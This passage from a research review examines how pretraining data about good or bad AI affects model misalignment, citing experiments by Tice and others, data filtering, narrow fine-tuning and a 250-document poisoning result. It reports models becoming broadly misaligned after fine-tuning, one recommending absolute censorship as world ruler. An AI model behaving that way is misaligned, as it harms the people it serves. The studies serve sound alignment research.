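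Tice and colleagues found a similar result. After post-training, the model pretrained with documents about bad AI throughout had a misalignment score of 27%, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added the documents about bad AI only near the end of pretraining, the score after post-training was about 45%. Bad examples therefore do not reliably help, and their timing seems to matter. When documents about good AI were included throughout training, removing other text about AI added little. The final score was 13% without this filtering and 16% with it.

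The findings about biology and toxicity are compatible because the first concerns what a model knows and the second concerns how it tends to behave. A model can't describe a laboratory procedure if neither its training data nor its prompt contains the necessary facts. But a polite and honest model already has almost all the facts it would need to be rude or deceptive. Post-training mostly changes how likely each behaviour is, and it can do that more precisely if the model already distinguishes between them. Filtering training data is therefore a reasonable way to withhold specialised knowledge, but removing every example of abuse or deception may make it harder to train a model to avoid them.

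The knowledge needed to attack a computer network is largely the same as the knowledge needed to defend it, so filtering it out would also make the model less useful for defence. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how well filtering can handle such overlaps.

### How long early data lasts

Some evidence suggests that early training has lasting effects. When Tice and colleagues further trained their finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless programming examples and multiple-choice questions, the misalignment scores stayed roughly the same as they were after post-training. This reduces the concern that ordinary fine-tuning would quickly erase the effect of the documents about good AI.

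Early exposure also helps with knowledge. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compared models that saw specialised text only in fine-tuning with models that also saw it during pretraining, mixed with general text. The specialised text covered chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens for each subject. The models that saw it in both stages ended with a lower loss on the subject and forgot less general knowledge. For music, models that saw the text only in fine-tuning needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. Early mixing probably helps because the general text keeps the model from overfitting to the specialised text, even when the model sees that text dozens of times. Most of the models had 1 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test their dispositions.

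Other results favour later training. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the score before post-training fell to 0.9% when documents about good AI appeared in the last 1 billion tokens, and to 9% when they appeared throughout. After post-training, the scores were 15% and 13% respectively. The late version used about a tenth as many of these documents, so most of the benefit did not depend on starting early.

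A disposition learned in pretraining also did not reliably protect models against narrow fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and every model became broadly misaligned. Even the model trained on documents about good AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Such misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 examples of good answers to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

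*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers a possible reason for these mixed results. It varied the share of "misaligned" examples in the pretraining of small models on artificial tasks, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave on one task. The share had little effect on how far the misbehaviour spread when that task was easy, but when it was hard, misbehaviour spread more widely in models that had seen more misaligned examples in pretraining. Early data may therefore matter most for behaviour that is difficult to learn later. This is a single study in an artificial setting, so it offers only tentative evidence about language models.

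The number of tokens in a data set is a poor measure of how it will change a model's behaviour. In later training, a few hundred examples can reverse a disposition if they all encourage the same behaviour, while 728 million tokens about programming may leave it unchanged because they rarely involve a choice between good and bad behaviour. Similarly, 250 planted documents implanted a behaviour in much larger models.

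Nobody has published a controlled test of alignment pretraining on a frontier model. Tice and colleagues ran each version once, at a cost of about $35,000, and left out the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use extensively. More post-training might erase the differences, or it might leave them in situations it does not cover. The multiple-choice questions could not settle this, because GPT-5.2 already scores below 1% on them. A better test would be to pretrain two large models that are identical except for the added documents, give both full post-training, and compare how they behave as agents on long tasks.
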